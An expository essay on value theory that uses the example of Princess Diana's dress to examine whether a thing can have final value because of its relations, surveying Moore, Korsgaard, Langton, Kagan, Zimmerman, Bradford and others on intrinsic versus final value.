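# Princess Diana's Dress and Value for Its Own Sake

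## Value in itself, value for its own sake and value as a means

Princess Diana's dress is an example from value theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what it is for something to be good or bad. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) argue that a dress that is valuable because it once belonged to Diana is valuable for its own sake. The example raises the question of whether a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relation to something else.

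On the traditional view, a dress cannot have value for its own sake because Princess Diana once owned it. To value something for its own sake is to value it for what it is in itself, and who once owned a dress is not part of that. Explaining why some philosophers came to doubt this view requires a few definitions.

Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking repeatedly why something is good. Helping people in need may be good because it satisfies their needs, and satisfying their needs may be good because it brings them pleasure. If someone then asks why pleasure is good, the answer may be that it just is. In that case pleasure has final value, while helping people and satisfying their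 needs have instrumental value. Philosophers have long disagreed about which things have final value. Hedonists admit only pleasure, while William Frankena's list ranges from life and knowledge to friendship, adventure and a good reputation, but includes no particular objects, such as a dress.

### Internal and relational properties

An internal property is one that a thing has regardless of anything outside it, such as the colour or cut of the dress. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen count a thing's relations to its own parts as internal, so a car's having four seats is an internal property of the car. A relational property, in their usage, is one that a thing has through its relation to something that is not part of it, such as the dress's having belonged to Diana.

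A thing's internal properties need not be essential, meaning properties it could not have lacked. The ship of Theseus, for example, has a certain colour and contains a certain plank. Both properties are internal to the ship, but it might have had neither, since the shipwright could have chosen different paint and another piece of wood. The internal properties of abstract objects are also essential. A set could not have had different members, for instance, because a set with different members would be a different set.

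Value depends on other properties. Suppose a critic calls one painting beautiful and another ugly, but concedes that they are alike in every other way, including colour, composition, history and setting. The verdict makes no sense, because nothing else about the paintings could account for the difference in beauty. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. A thing's value supervenes on certain of its other properties if the value cannot differ unless they do. Those properties form the supervenience base and explain what makes the thing good. Supervenience does not settle whether the base is internal, relational or a mixture of the two, which is the point in dispute over the dress.

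Supervenience is also different from getting value from another valuable thing, because even a value that derives from no other value supervenes on something. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, helping people may be good only because the pleasant experiences it causes are good, which would make its value derivative. The value of the experiences supervenes on their being pleasant, but being pleasant is a feature of the experiences, not a further good from which they get their value.

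### Moore and the isolation test

G. E. Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, set out to give a precise definition of value in itself because he knew of no existing one. On his definition, a kind of value is intrinsic if whether a thing has it, and to what degree, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing". He contrasted this with an evolutionary theory on which "better" means only "more favoured in the struggle for existence". Being favoured in this way is objective, since it does not depend on anybody's feelings, but it does depend on circumstances, so the same type of creature could be better in one setting and worse in another. Moore thought that people who insist that goodness is objective mostly want to rule out this sort of variation, and that "intrinsic" is the right word for what they mean.

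Moore's definition has two consequences. One and the same thing cannot have intrinsic value in some circumstances and lack it, or have less of it, in others. And anything exactly like that thing must have the same value to the same degree. Moore meant the "must" strictly. A duplicate would need to have the same value even in a universe with different laws of nature, just as any patch exactly like a given yellow patch would have to be yellow there. So it is not enough that the laws of nature give exactly similar things the same value, or that no two such things happen to differ in value, which would be trivially true if every valuable thing were unique. Moore admitted that he could not say what kind of necessity this was.

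For Moore, two things can be exactly alike even if their surroundings differ. A patch of colour with a red ring around it can be exactly like a patch without one. By the same reasoning, a perfect copy of Diana's dress is exactly like the original, so the two must have the same intrinsic value. If the original is worth more, the extra value is not intrinsic.

Moore had earlier proposed a thought experiment, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), for deciding what is good in itself. One imagines a thing existing "in absolute isolation", with nothing else in the universe, and judges whether its existence would be good. Things that are valuable only as a means fail this test. A coin alone in the universe could buy nothing, so it would lose whatever worth it seemed to have. Moore wanted to expose cases like this, in which people think something is good in itself because they cannot do without it.

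The test makes intrinsic value and final value look like the same thing. An object in isolation keeps its internal properties but loses its relations to everything else, so any value it still has must depend on those properties. If the things that keep their value in isolation are exactly the things that are good for their own sake, then whatever is good for its own sake is good because of its intrinsic nature.

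Isolation, however, removes all of a thing's relations, not only its usefulness. A dress alone in the universe would be useful to nobody, and it would also never have belonged to anybody. We would therefore expect it to lose its value in the thought experiment whether it had been valuable only as a means or had final value because of its history. The isolation test can distinguish these two possibilities only if we already accept that final value never depends on relations.

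### Korsgaard's two distinctions

In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Christine Korsgaard (1983) argued that philosophers commonly conflated two distinctions when they divided goods into intrinsic and instrumental. The first distinction concerns where a thing's goodness comes from. An intrinsically good thing has its goodness in itself, while an extrinsically good thing gets its goodness from some other source. The second concerns how people value a thing. They may value it for its own sake, or as an end, or they may value it instrumentally, for the sake of something else. Korsgaard's examples of things valued instrumentally are tools, money and chores.

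If a piece of music is good only because people find it pleasant to hear, its goodness depends on something outside it, so it is not intrinsically good. Anyone who runs the contrasts together, and so treats "instrumental" as the only alternative, must then call the music a mere means to pleasure. Korsgaard counted this result among the serious consequences of the confusion. On her reading, Moore and Immanuel Kant both kept the contrasts apart but disagreed on a substantive point. Kant allowed that some things are good as ends because of the interest people take in them, and Moore denied it.

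Once the contrasts are separate, they cross. Rae Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, discusses cases that fill all four places.

| | People value it for its own sake | People value it as a means |
|---|---|---|
| **It has intrinsic value** | A good will, in Kant's ethics | A person whom a schemer uses for his plans |
| **It has extrinsic value** | Happiness, in Kant's ethics | Money, for most people |

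Everyone wants happiness for its own sake, but Kant held that it is good only when a good will accompanies it, so the happiness of a thoroughly wicked person is not good at all. On this view, happiness is valued for its own sake, but its goodness depends on something else. Korsgaard wanted to make room for this combination, and Diana's dress would be another example of it.

### Valued and valuable

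Korsgaard's scheme is awkward in one respect, and so is the table based on it. Langton observes that one contrast is about the ways things have value and the other is about the ways people value things, and that how people value a thing may not match the value it has. A child may value a tattered teddy bear for its own sake although, in Langton's example, the bear has no value. A miser foolishly values money for its own sake. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone knew what it could do, so a thing can be valuable as a means while nobody values it as one.

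The difference between being valued and being valuable matters a great deal for the dress. Diana's admirers treasure it, which is a fact about them. Whether the dress is valuable for its own sake is a further question, roughly whether it merits being treasured in that way. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen note that Korsgaard does not clearly distinguish the two, and say that their own subject is what is valuable.

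Langton repairs the scheme by applying both contrasts separately to having value and to valuing. Instrumental value is then a kind of extrinsic value, because a thing has it from its effects, which are outside the thing. A schemer can still treat an intrinsically valuable person as a mere means, and one object can have both intrinsic and instrumental value, as a knife might be beautiful in itself and also cut well. But no single value can be both intrinsic and instrumental, so the only contested combination left is value that is both extrinsic and final.

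Langton's other, less obvious amendment is that we can value a thing for the sake of something else without treating it as a means. Rudolph, a character in one of her examples, values his wedding ring for the sake of its association with his marriage, not for its own sake. He doesn't value it for its effects either, though it may have some, such as making him uneasy while flirting. So showing that the dress is no mere means does not establish that it has final value, since it might be like Rudolph's ring.

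### The disputed claim

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen defend the claim that "there are final values that are not intrinsic." They credit Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill with arguing for it earlier, though they think some of those arguments fail. The converse claim, that all intrinsic values are final, is hardly disputed. The only exception they know of is Moore, who in his *Ethics* (1912) reserved "good for its own sake" for things with no bad or indifferent parts. They set that usage aside.

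Jonas Olson, who sides with the newer view, calls it conditionalism and the older view intrinsicalism. Intrinsicalists, Moore among them, hold that a thing's final value supervenes solely on its intrinsic features. Conditionalists hold that it may supervene on other features as well, so that a thing's final value can vary with its context. Conditionalists can still grant that some things, such as pleasure, are good through their internal character alone. But intrinsicalism is a claim about every final value, so a single genuine exception would refute it, which is why philosophers have argued so much about whether the dress is one.

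Whether final value can be accidental is a separate question from the one that divides the camps. It is an accident that Diana, and not somebody else, owned the dress, but this does not show that the value doesn't belong to the dress, because internal properties can be accidental too. If the ship of Theseus is valuable for its colour, that value is intrinsic, because colour is internal, yet the ship would have lacked it if painted a different colour. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen therefore distinguish intrinsic value from essential value, which a thing has in every possible situation in which it exists. They disagree with Moore, who insisted that the same thing always has the same intrinsic value, which seems to make every relevant internal property a necessary one. They suggest that his examples misled him, since he wrote mostly about patches of colour, which, unlike ships and dresses,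 plausibly could not have looked any different.

Many philosophers use "intrinsic value" for what Korsgaard calls final value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry follows this older usage, noting that it does not mean to prejudge the dispute, and Kagan recommended in 1998 that everyone adopt it. The claim that intrinsic value can depend on a thing's relations is therefore false by definition in Moore's sense of the term, but in Kagan's sense it is a serious thesis, conditionalism. From here on, "intrinsic value" means value that depends only on internal properties, and "final value" means the value a thing has for its own sake. "Final value" also replaces Kagan's "intrinsic value" where he uses it to mean this.

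## How the dress is meant to prove the point

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agreed with Korsgaard that final value need not be intrinsic, but they thought her argument for this failed. Korsgaard had reasoned that if something is good as an end because people take an interest in it, its goodness comes from those people and must therefore be extrinsic. If this argument worked, it would show that a great many ends are extrinsically good, with no need for examples like the dress.

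### Two meanings of "source"

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that "source" can mean either the supervenience base, which is the set of properties that make the thing good, or the constitutive ground, which is whatever gives those properties their power to make it good. On a subjectivist theory of value, the constitutive ground consists of people's attitudes, such as their preferences.

They explain the difference with a chess analogy, which Rønnow-Rasmussen works through in detail in *Subjectivism and Objectivism* (2003). A white rook stands on a1 and the black queen on a7, with nothing between them, so the rook may take the queen. If another piece stood in the way, it could not. The move's legality therefore depends on the position on the board, which is its supervenience base. But rooks move in straight lines only because chess players follow a convention. That convention, which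 is not on the board, is the constitutive ground of the move's legality.

Value could work in the same way. Suppose that things are valuable only because people prefer them, and that people prefer pleasure for the way it feels. The preferences are external to the pleasure, but the feeling that makes it good is internal to it. Pleasure would then have intrinsic value even though people's preferences give it that value. So intrinsicalism could be true even if Korsgaard is right that our interest is the source of every end's value, in the sense of its constitutive ground.

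Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suggest two ways to tell the base from the ground. One is to consider other possible worlds. A thing must have the base properties in every world where it has the value, but the ground can be absent, because people have preferences about situations in which they would not have those preferences. Rønnow-Rasmussen, for example, prefers now not to be kept alive by every possible means when he is old, despite good evidence that most old people want to go on living. Similarly, our actual preference for pleasure might make pleasure valuable even in a world where nobody wanted it. The two authors admit that the chess analogy fails here, since under different conventions the same move would be illegal.

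The other way is to look at people's reasons. Someone who protects a painting for its own sake will point to its colours and composition, which belong to the base. Her liking for the painting may move her to act, but she would not give it as her reason.

Michael Zimmerman, who defends intrinsicalism, objected to the test of other possible worlds. Suppose our preferences make an object valuable in a world where nobody prefers it. In that world, the object still has the relational property of being preferred in the actual world. We could include this property in the supervenience base, which would make the value extrinsic. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen do not deny that there are such properties, but they find the proposal unattractive because our preference for a thing is not a reason for acting for that thing's own sake.

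Zimmerman seems right that the test of other worlds cannot by itself separate the base from the ground, so the distinction depends heavily on the claim about reasons. Korsgaard would not readily grant that claim. In a 1997 paper, she held that we have a reason to take the means to an end only if we think that our willing the end is a reason for it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen quote this paper and side with John Broome, who criticised her view, but her view suggests that her 1983 argument was not simply a slip.

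They find the same conflation in a 1992 paper by Kagan. He argued that on a radically subjectivist theory nothing could have intrinsic value, because nothing would be valuable as an end unless some creature valued it. He again treats the creature's attitude as part of what makes the thing good, when subjectivists need only say that the attitude is the constitutive ground.

### How Korsgaard's view changed

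Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen credit Bengt Brülde with noticing a further ambiguity in "source". Saying that a thing has the source of its value in itself may mean that it does not inherit its value from another valuable thing. In 1983 Korsgaard wrote as if ends inherit their value from the good will of the person who chooses them. Critics asked why something that confers value must itself be valuable, and Langton observes that chicken manure can produce good roses and war can produce good poets.

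Korsgaard later gave up the idea that value passes from us to our ends like a substance. In *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021), she explains that she was once inclined to think humanity has something like intrinsic value, but then decided that, on Kant's view, valuing agents must confer all value, including their own. She also no longer relies on the principle that the condition of all value must itself be valuable. She now argues that to value people is to confer value on what they choose or care about. Someone who treats his own interests as worth pursuing just because they are his therefore shows that he values himself. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025), she defends the priority of what is good for someone, as distinct from what is "just-plain-good" or good of its kind.

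None of this answers the complaint about the two meanings of "source". Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that in 1998 Korsgaard still held that our ends have extrinsic value because our choices confer it. Langton gives another reason to doubt that inference, arguing that value can be both conferred and intrinsic. If human beings confer value on themselves, their value depends on an act of conferring but not on anything outside them, so a person alone in the universe could have it.

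### The argument from the dress

A better argument for conditionalism would need a thing whose final value has a relation in its supervenience base. Kagan and O'Neill had already suggested that rarity might be such a relation, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen added the dress. They present the example in a few sentences, but the argument has five steps:

1. Diana's dress is valuable because it has belonged to Diana.
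2. Having belonged to Diana is a relational property of the dress.
3. So the value of the dress supervenes, at least in part, on a relational property, which means that it is not intrinsic.
4. The dress is valuable for its own sake, and not merely as a means.
5. So the dress has a final value that is not intrinsic.

The relation in the first step is ownership, which differs from wearing because Diana might have worn a borrowed dress or owned one she never wore. The argument would work equally well with wearing, which is also a relation, but it would then apply to a different set of dresses.

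A pair of dresses can illustrate the first three steps, although Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen do not use one. Suppose that a dressmaker cuts two dresses to the same pattern from the same roll of silk, and that they are alike down to a loose thread at the hem. Diana buys one, and the other stays in the shop. If a museum found that it had been displaying the wrong dress, it would want to exchange it for hers, even though no visitor could tell them apart. The reason must lie in the history of the dresses, because the dresses themselves do not supply one. (They do consist of different pieces of silk, but nobody cares about that.)

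The example does not help with the fourth step, however. The museum might want Diana's dress only because it would sell more tickets.

### Is the dress only a means?

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen themselves raise an objection to the fourth step. The dress may be valuable only because it gives us an indirect connection to Diana, whom we admire or find important. In that case the connection would have final value, and the dress would be a means to it.

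Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the desire for a connection with Diana may be part of what causes people to value the dress, but that this doesn't make their attitude instrumental. Loneliness may lead someone to look for company, and he may still come to value a friend for the friend's own sake. Similarly, people who idolise Diana do not simply find her dress useful for some purpose. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen compare the dress to a wilderness that humans have never touched, an example they take from O'Neill. The wilderness would keep its value for us even if we could never go there, so its value does not depend on letting us come into contact with something untouched.

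The point about causes is correct, but it shows only that the dress might not be a mere means. The comparison with the wilderness is more useful because it suggests asking whether Diana's admirers would think it a loss if someone destroyed a dress that none of them would ever have seen. Many of them probably would, which is hard to explain if they want the dress only for the connection it gives them.

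But that test shows only how people value the dress, and someone who thinks the admirers foolish could still deny that the dress merits their attitude. The admirers also might not value the dress for its own sake. They might value it for an association, as Langton's Rudolph values his wedding ring. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, treats mementos as things we value non-instrumentally because they connect us to people we care about. It treats as a separate question whether the memento is of ultimate concern or only contributes value to something larger.

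Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen allow, in a footnote about rare stamps, that some values may be neither for a thing's own sake nor for the sake of something else. So their reply to the objection cannot establish the fourth step just by ruling out that the dress is valuable for the sake of something else. In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker makes this gap part of his case against the example. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen need the positive claim that the dress is itself the thing worth treasuring, and they support it mainly by relying on readers to recognise the attitude they describe.

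### Other examples

If the dress has final value because of a relation, many other things may too. The main examples in the literature use different relations.

| Example | Who proposed it | What its value depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An untouched wilderness | O'Neill | The absence of human contact |
| A rare stamp | Monroe Beardsley | How few others like it exist |
| Napoleon's hat | Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen | Its connection to Napoleon |
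| Abraham Lincoln's pen | Kagan | Its use in signing the Emancipation Proclamation |
| A mink coat or an enamelled frying pan | Korsgaard | Its usefulness, among other things |

Napoleon's hat, a gun used at the battle of Verdun and an original painting are the closest examples to the dress, if the painting is valuable partly because the artist made it rather than a copyist. Each has a causal relation to a person, object or event that stands out in some way. The wilderness is different because its value depends on people having had nothing to do with it.

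Beardsley's stamp, from a 1965 paper, is the earliest example in the table, but on Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's reading he did not use it to support conditionalism. He thought that the stamp's rarity made it valuable and that the stamp was not valuable for the sake of anything else. Yet he would not call it valuable for its own sake, since the post office could take away its value, without altering the stamp, by printing a few hundred million more. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this assumes that final value must depend on the properties a thing has in itself, which conditionalists deny.

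The final value of the pen, the coat and the frying pan seems, oddly, to depend on their usefulness. In *Rethinking intrinsic value* (1998), Kagan argues that we should at least be open to this possibility. Lincoln's pen is his best-known case, and Tucker thinks it is the conditionalists' most powerful example. The pen was once the means to a great deal of good. Kagan suggests that because of this history we could now reasonably value the pen for its own sake, and that destroying it would make the world worse. Without that history, the pen would probably have no final value.

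A mink coat, unlike the pen, is still useful. Korsgaard points out that people who want a mink coat will not accept a plastic parka in its place, even if the parka protects them better from the cold. They might put the coat on a list of things they have always wanted, next to travel or peace of mind. But if human beings did not respond to cold as they do, nobody would care about coats. Korsgaard says much the same of handsome china and gorgeously enamelled frying pans, which people might choose partly for their own sakes, but only given the role such things play in their lives.

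Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call these cases "somewhat paradoxical". They seem less paradoxical if we distinguish what makes a thing valuable from what it is valuable for the sake of. Keeping people warm may be part of what makes the coat worth treasuring, even though people do not treasure it for the sake of warmth. If they did, the parka would do just as well. Usefulness is also not enough by itself, since an ordinary parka is useful but has no final value. And the coat's final value may not depend on its instrumental value as such. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen mention the alternative that both depend on the same relational property, here something like the coat's capacity to keep its wearer warm.

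### Why should rarity count?

Zimmerman doubted that rarity could give a stamp final value. A stamp also has the relational property of helping people to communicate. This makes it valuable, but nobody thinks that it makes the stamp valuable for its own sake. He saw no reason to treat rarity differently.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this "a fair worry" and do not try to answer it. They point out that the same question arises about internal properties, since only some of them make a thing valuable for its own sake. A painting's composition may do so, for instance, while its weight does not. Explaining the difference requires a substantive theory of value, a theory of which things are good and why. Their own claim belongs to the formal theory of value, which is about what kinds of value there are and how they are related. They want to know what kind of value a rare stamp or Diana's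 dress would have if people were right to value it as they do.

This is a reasonable division of labour, and it lets someone who cares nothing for royal dresses accept the argument. But a purely formal argument can show only that there could be final values that are not intrinsic, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen set out to defend the claim that there are some. For that they need at least one case in which valuing a thing in this way is justified. The variety of the examples helps, because an intrinsicalist who relies on substantive doubts has to reject all of them, and someone who thinks little of mink coats may find it harder to dismiss an untouched wilderness.

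In *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons* (2023), Gwen Bradford concludes that being one of a kind does not add to a thing's final value. She does not defend intrinsicalism, and says that other relational properties can give things final value. She argues against the view, which she finds in both Beardsley and Kagan, that uniqueness enhances the value of things already valuable for their own sake. Neither of them thought that uniqueness could create value from nothing. If a machine fault produced a single toothbrush shaped like a corkscrew, it would be unique but not valuable for its own sake.

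Bradford starts from the widely held principle that we have some reason to promote whatever has final value. If uniqueness adds to final value, we have some reason to promote uniqueness, but she cannot find a sensible way to do so. Printing more copies of a rare stamp would make it common. Painting green and white stripes on a Stradivarius violin would make it more distinctive, but there is no reason to do that. About 650 Stradivarius instruments survive, and destroying all but one would make the last one unique. The loss would obviously outweigh any gain, but Bradford thinks there is no reason at all to destroy them.

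One could reply that uniqueness adds so little value that we fail to notice the reason. But then it would be hard to explain why we should protect the last Stradivarius much more carefully than any of the 650 that exist now, which musicians carry around in taxis. One could also reject the principle and say that some valuable things should be preserved rather than promoted. Bradford answers that this does not explain why we have reason to preserve unique things but not to make more of them, or why the reason to preserve something is so much stronger when only one is left.

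Bradford's own explanation is that another kind of uniqueness matters in these cases. No new thing can acquire certain properties, such as having been worn by Princess Diana. Several dresses have this property, but there will never be any more of them. Bradford says that a thing has irreplaceable value if a property like this is part of what makes it good. If we lost it, even something better could not fully replace it.

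The fewer such things remain, the stronger our reason to protect each of them. Bradford illustrates this with the curve *y* = 100/*x*, where *x* is the number of things left and *y* is the strength of the reason to protect any one of them. The strength is 50 when two are left and 100 when only one is. The last one is harder to replace, but it has no more final value than before, so nobody gains a reason to destroy the others. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say that each of Napoleon's hats may be worth considerably less if many of them are still around. Bradford's view suggests a different account, on which each hat would have the same final value however many there were, but would be easier to do without.

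Bradford's conclusion therefore counts against the rare stamp, at least if rarity is supposed to increase its final value, but not against the dress. But it does not settle whether the dress is valuable. She notes that virtually everything has some property that no new thing could acquire. A dead stranger's old coat would have one, as Diana's dress does. Such a property gives a thing irreplaceable value only if it is part of what makes the thing good.

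## Does the value belong to the dress or to a fact about it?

Intrinsicalists can accept that Diana's ownership matters and reply that the argument from the dress is mistaken about what has final value. On their account, final value belongs to a state of affairs, which we express with a "that" clause (for example, that Diana's dress exists), rather than to the dress itself.

### How the reduction works

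Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this move a reduction because it explains the value of a thing by the value of a state of affairs. It replaces the claim that the dress is valuable for its own sake because it belonged to Diana with the claim that it is intrinsically good that Diana's dress exists. Having belonged to Diana is a relational property of the dress, but her ownership is part of the state of affairs, so the relation is internal to the state. If the state is good because of that relation, the state's value depends only on its internal properties. An intrinsicalist who can treat every other example the same way has no exceptions to explain.

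W. D. Ross held a view of this kind in *The Right and the Good* (1930), arguing that only facts can have ultimate value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies his view to Korsgaard's enamelled frying pan. Ross would assign final value to the fact that the pan has a certain place in people's lives, or to the more general fact that something has that place. He could then allow the pan a kind of extrinsic value because of its relation to that fact. The dress would have extrinsic value in the same way, so the reduction does not make it worthless.

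Philosophers who hold this view disagree about what states are. Roderick Chisholm ascribed value even to states of affairs that do not obtain, such as everyone's being happy, while Ross ascribed it only to those that do. In the third chapter of *The Nature of Intrinsic Value* (2001), Zimmerman ascribed it to particular instances of states of affairs.

### Why would anyone want a reduction?

People call dresses, paintings and friends valuable without mentioning states of affairs, so the proposal that all value belongs to states of affairs needs some motivation. One attraction is that logicians have worked out in some detail how phrases like "it is good that" behave, and a philosopher who accepts the proposal can use their results.

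Another attraction is that values become easier to add up. Suppose a whole consists of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30. We would expect the whole to be worth 60, but it also contains each pair of these goods. The pairs are worth 30, 40 and 50, so counting them as well would give 180. The usual remedy is to count only "basic" goods. Zimmerman suggests, roughly, that a state is basic if it has final value and none of its proper parts do. Adding up values this way is simpler if all the goods are states. We can also reduce a state to the components that matter, whereas a dress cannot lose most of its features and still exist. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen grant these advantages but warn that a theory can be easy to use because it leaves things out.

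They find a more compelling reason in the idea that to be valuable is to merit preference. We seem to prefer states rather than things. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange prefers eating or having the apple. If that idea is right and only states can be preferred, then only states can be valuable. The same conclusion follows if value is whatever we ought to promote, since to promote something is to bring about a state.

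### Which comes first, the dress or the state?

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that the reduction gets the order of explanation backwards. If it is good that an untouched wilderness exists, this is because the wilderness itself is valuable, so the state of affairs gets its value from the thing. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), goes further, suggesting that the existence of something is valuable only if it makes sense to care about the thing itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen do not need such a general claim. Their objection is intuitive, but it will not persuade a convinced opponent, who denies that the wilderness has any final value.

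Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also question whether the existence of a valuable thing is always good. We take Diana's dress to be valuable, but they doubt that we think the world a better place for having it. Kant held that judging an object beautiful does not commit us to thinking its existence valuable. Anderson gives the example of loving a person who is gravely ill, when the best way to express that love may be to wish that he die quickly.

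Anderson's example is weaker than it looks, because a defender of states could say that the sick man's continued existence is good in itself but outweighed by his suffering. The dress is a better test because nothing outweighs whatever value its existence has, but intuitions about it differ. Kagan thinks the world would be worse if someone destroyed Lincoln's pen, and he would presumably think the same of a dress that mattered in the same way.

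It is also hard to say which state is supposed to be good. It might be that the dress exists, or that it continues to exist now that it exists at all. Or perhaps neither state is good, but it would be bad if the dress ceased to exist, or only if someone wilfully destroyed it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen see no reason to expect a single right answer.

Whether the value belongs to the dress or to a fact about it affects what people have reason to do. If it is good simply that a dress of Diana's exists, then she had some reason, while she was alive, to buy more dresses for the good of the world, which is hard to believe. We can avoid this result by saying instead that it is good that an existing dress survives. But then we need to explain why its survival is good when its creation was not, and the natural answer is that there is now a valuable dress to look after.

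### Persson's alternative

Ingmar Persson suggested to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen that the dress's value could be reduced to the value of a state other than its existence. On his proposal, to call the dress valuable because it belonged to Diana is to say that it is good that the dress belonged to her. This avoids the objection that the reduction gets the order of explanation backwards. The existence of the dress may be good because the dress is good, but it would be odd to say that the dress's having belonged to Diana is good for that reason.

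They answer that the new claim is implausible. People who treasure the dress do not usually think it a good thing that Diana in particular owned it. Olson (2002) reports another of their objections in *Om värdebärare och värdereduktion*, a Swedish paper on the bearers of value. If it is good that a certain stamp is rare, we can ask why it is good that this stamp is rare and not some other one. The particular stamp seems to contribute nothing except that it happens to have the property.

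The past tense is also a problem. If someone burned the dress tomorrow, it would still be true that it had belonged to Diana. The supposedly good state would still obtain, so we would have lost nothing of final value. Persson could reply that a dress must exist to have any properties, including this one. But then the state includes the dress's existence, and we have to ask again whether the state is good because the dress is good.

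### Cherishing and preferring

These replies do not answer the argument from preference. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept its starting point, the fitting-attitude analysis, on which to be valuable is to be a fitting object of a favourable response, but they reject the assumption that the response must be preference or promotion. Franz Brentano, who gave an early version of the analysis in 1889, had in mind emotions such as love, and later writers have added admiration and respect. Protecting a thing and caring for it are also favourable responses.

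Marcia Baron, whom Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen quote, argues that different values call for different responses. We should maximise some, exemplify others in our own lives, and honour others by not violating them. On this view, we should protect an untouched wilderness, and cherish and preserve Diana's dress. The response is to the dress itself, so the dress can have final value in its own right. Anderson concludes from similar considerations that only things and persons have ultimate value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that both things and states can have it, because some fitting responses are to things and some are to states.

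They concede to Ross that an end, in the sense of an aim, is always that something be the case, and that a dress is therefore not an aim. For this reason they think "value as an end" is a misleading name for the value of a dress, and they prefer "value for its own sake".

If cherishing, respecting and the rest were just complicated preferences about states, the reduction would be viable again. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen admit this, but they think such attitudes are too complex to be treated that way, and cite David Velleman's attempt to show that love does not consist in wanting any particular states of affairs. Someone who cherishes the dress will want it to stay clean and dry, and will be sorry if it tears. The same may be true of an insurer who has no concern for the dress itself. If we have to mention that concern to explain which preferences count as cherishing, we have not reduced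 cherishing to preference.

Even betterness may not always be a matter of preferring one state to another. Rabinowicz gave the example that Bartók's fourth quartet is better than his third. This does not seem to mean that we should prefer the existence of the fourth to that of the third, or prefer to hear the fourth played.

### Zimmerman's argument

Zimmerman accepts the fitting-attitude analysis but denies that it helps the dress. His argument depends on the premise that final value is never derivative.

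1. If something has final value, it does not have that value because something else is good. Its value is where explanation stops.
2. If we can give no helpful explanation of why a thing is good, then it is good "as such", meaning in virtue of its own nature.
3. A thing's nature is internal to it, so final value is intrinsic.
4. We can helpfully explain why the dress is good, namely by saying that it belonged to Diana.
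5. So the value of the dress is derivative, and the dress does not have final value.

Zimmerman uses pleasure as his model of something with final value. If someone asks why a state of pleasure is good, we can answer only that it is a state of pleasure, which explains very little. People who attribute final value to the dress can say more about why it is good, and Zimmerman takes this as evidence that they have not yet identified what has final value.

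The weak point is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. The dress's value supervenes on its having belonged to Diana, but that fact is not another valuable thing from which the dress gets its value. A painting may be valuable for its own sake because of its composition, and a critic can explain this at length without making its value derivative. The first premise is plausible if it means that final value does not come from another good, but Zimmerman needs it to mean that final value has no informative explanation.

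Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe that if some things are good only for the sake of others, the chain may have to end in something good for its own sake. This shows at most that there are final values, and leaves open whether they depend on relations.

Zimmerman has two replies to the point about cherishing. First, we can often direct the same attitude at a state. We may admire John for his display of courage, but we may also admire the display, and our admiration for John may derive from our admiration for the display. Second, the dress and the state could merit different responses without both having final value. Perhaps we should treasure the dress, but for the sake of the fact that it belonged to Diana.

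This second reply gives up the claim that the value of the dress is the same thing as the value of a state, although it would still save intrinsicalism if the dress had only derivative value. The reply is also puzzling, because someone who mends a torn hem does it for the sake of the dress. It is hard to see how she could be doing it for the sake of a fact about the past, which will be the same whether she mends the dress or not. Zimmerman could answer that people honour past events by looking after their relics, which would make the dress like Rudolph's wedding ring.

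### What would a successful reduction achieve?

Kagan, whose examples are similar to the dress, is much more open to the reduction. In his 1998 paper he allowed that facts might be the only true bearers of final value. Which objects a fact concerns is plausibly an internal property of that fact, so the fact that Lincoln's pen exists could have its value intrinsically. One could then accept both intrinsicalism and all of Kagan's examples. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen consider this the decisive difference between his position and theirs, because they see little point in arguing for final values that are not intrinsic if all of them could be turned into intrinsic values of states.

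Kagan's attitude is understandable, because intrinsicalism would survive only in a weaker form. Moore's principle was supposed to help determine which things are good. It implied, for instance, that a perfect copy of the dress must be exactly as good as the original. If we may always include a troublesome relation in the state of affairs that has the value, the principle no longer rules out treasuring the original and throwing away the copy.

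### Tropes

Olson agrees that states of affairs are the wrong bearers of value and proposes tropes instead, which are particular instances of properties. The redness of one apple is a different trope from the redness of another, even if the two match perfectly, and each is located where its apple is. Olson does not return to the dress, but the relevant trope would be this dress's having been Diana's. He thinks that we often value tropes when we seem to value things, as when we value the warmth of the sun or the excitement of a football match. If a wine has a beautiful clear colour but tastes terrible, we can simply say that the colour trope is good and the taste trope is bad.

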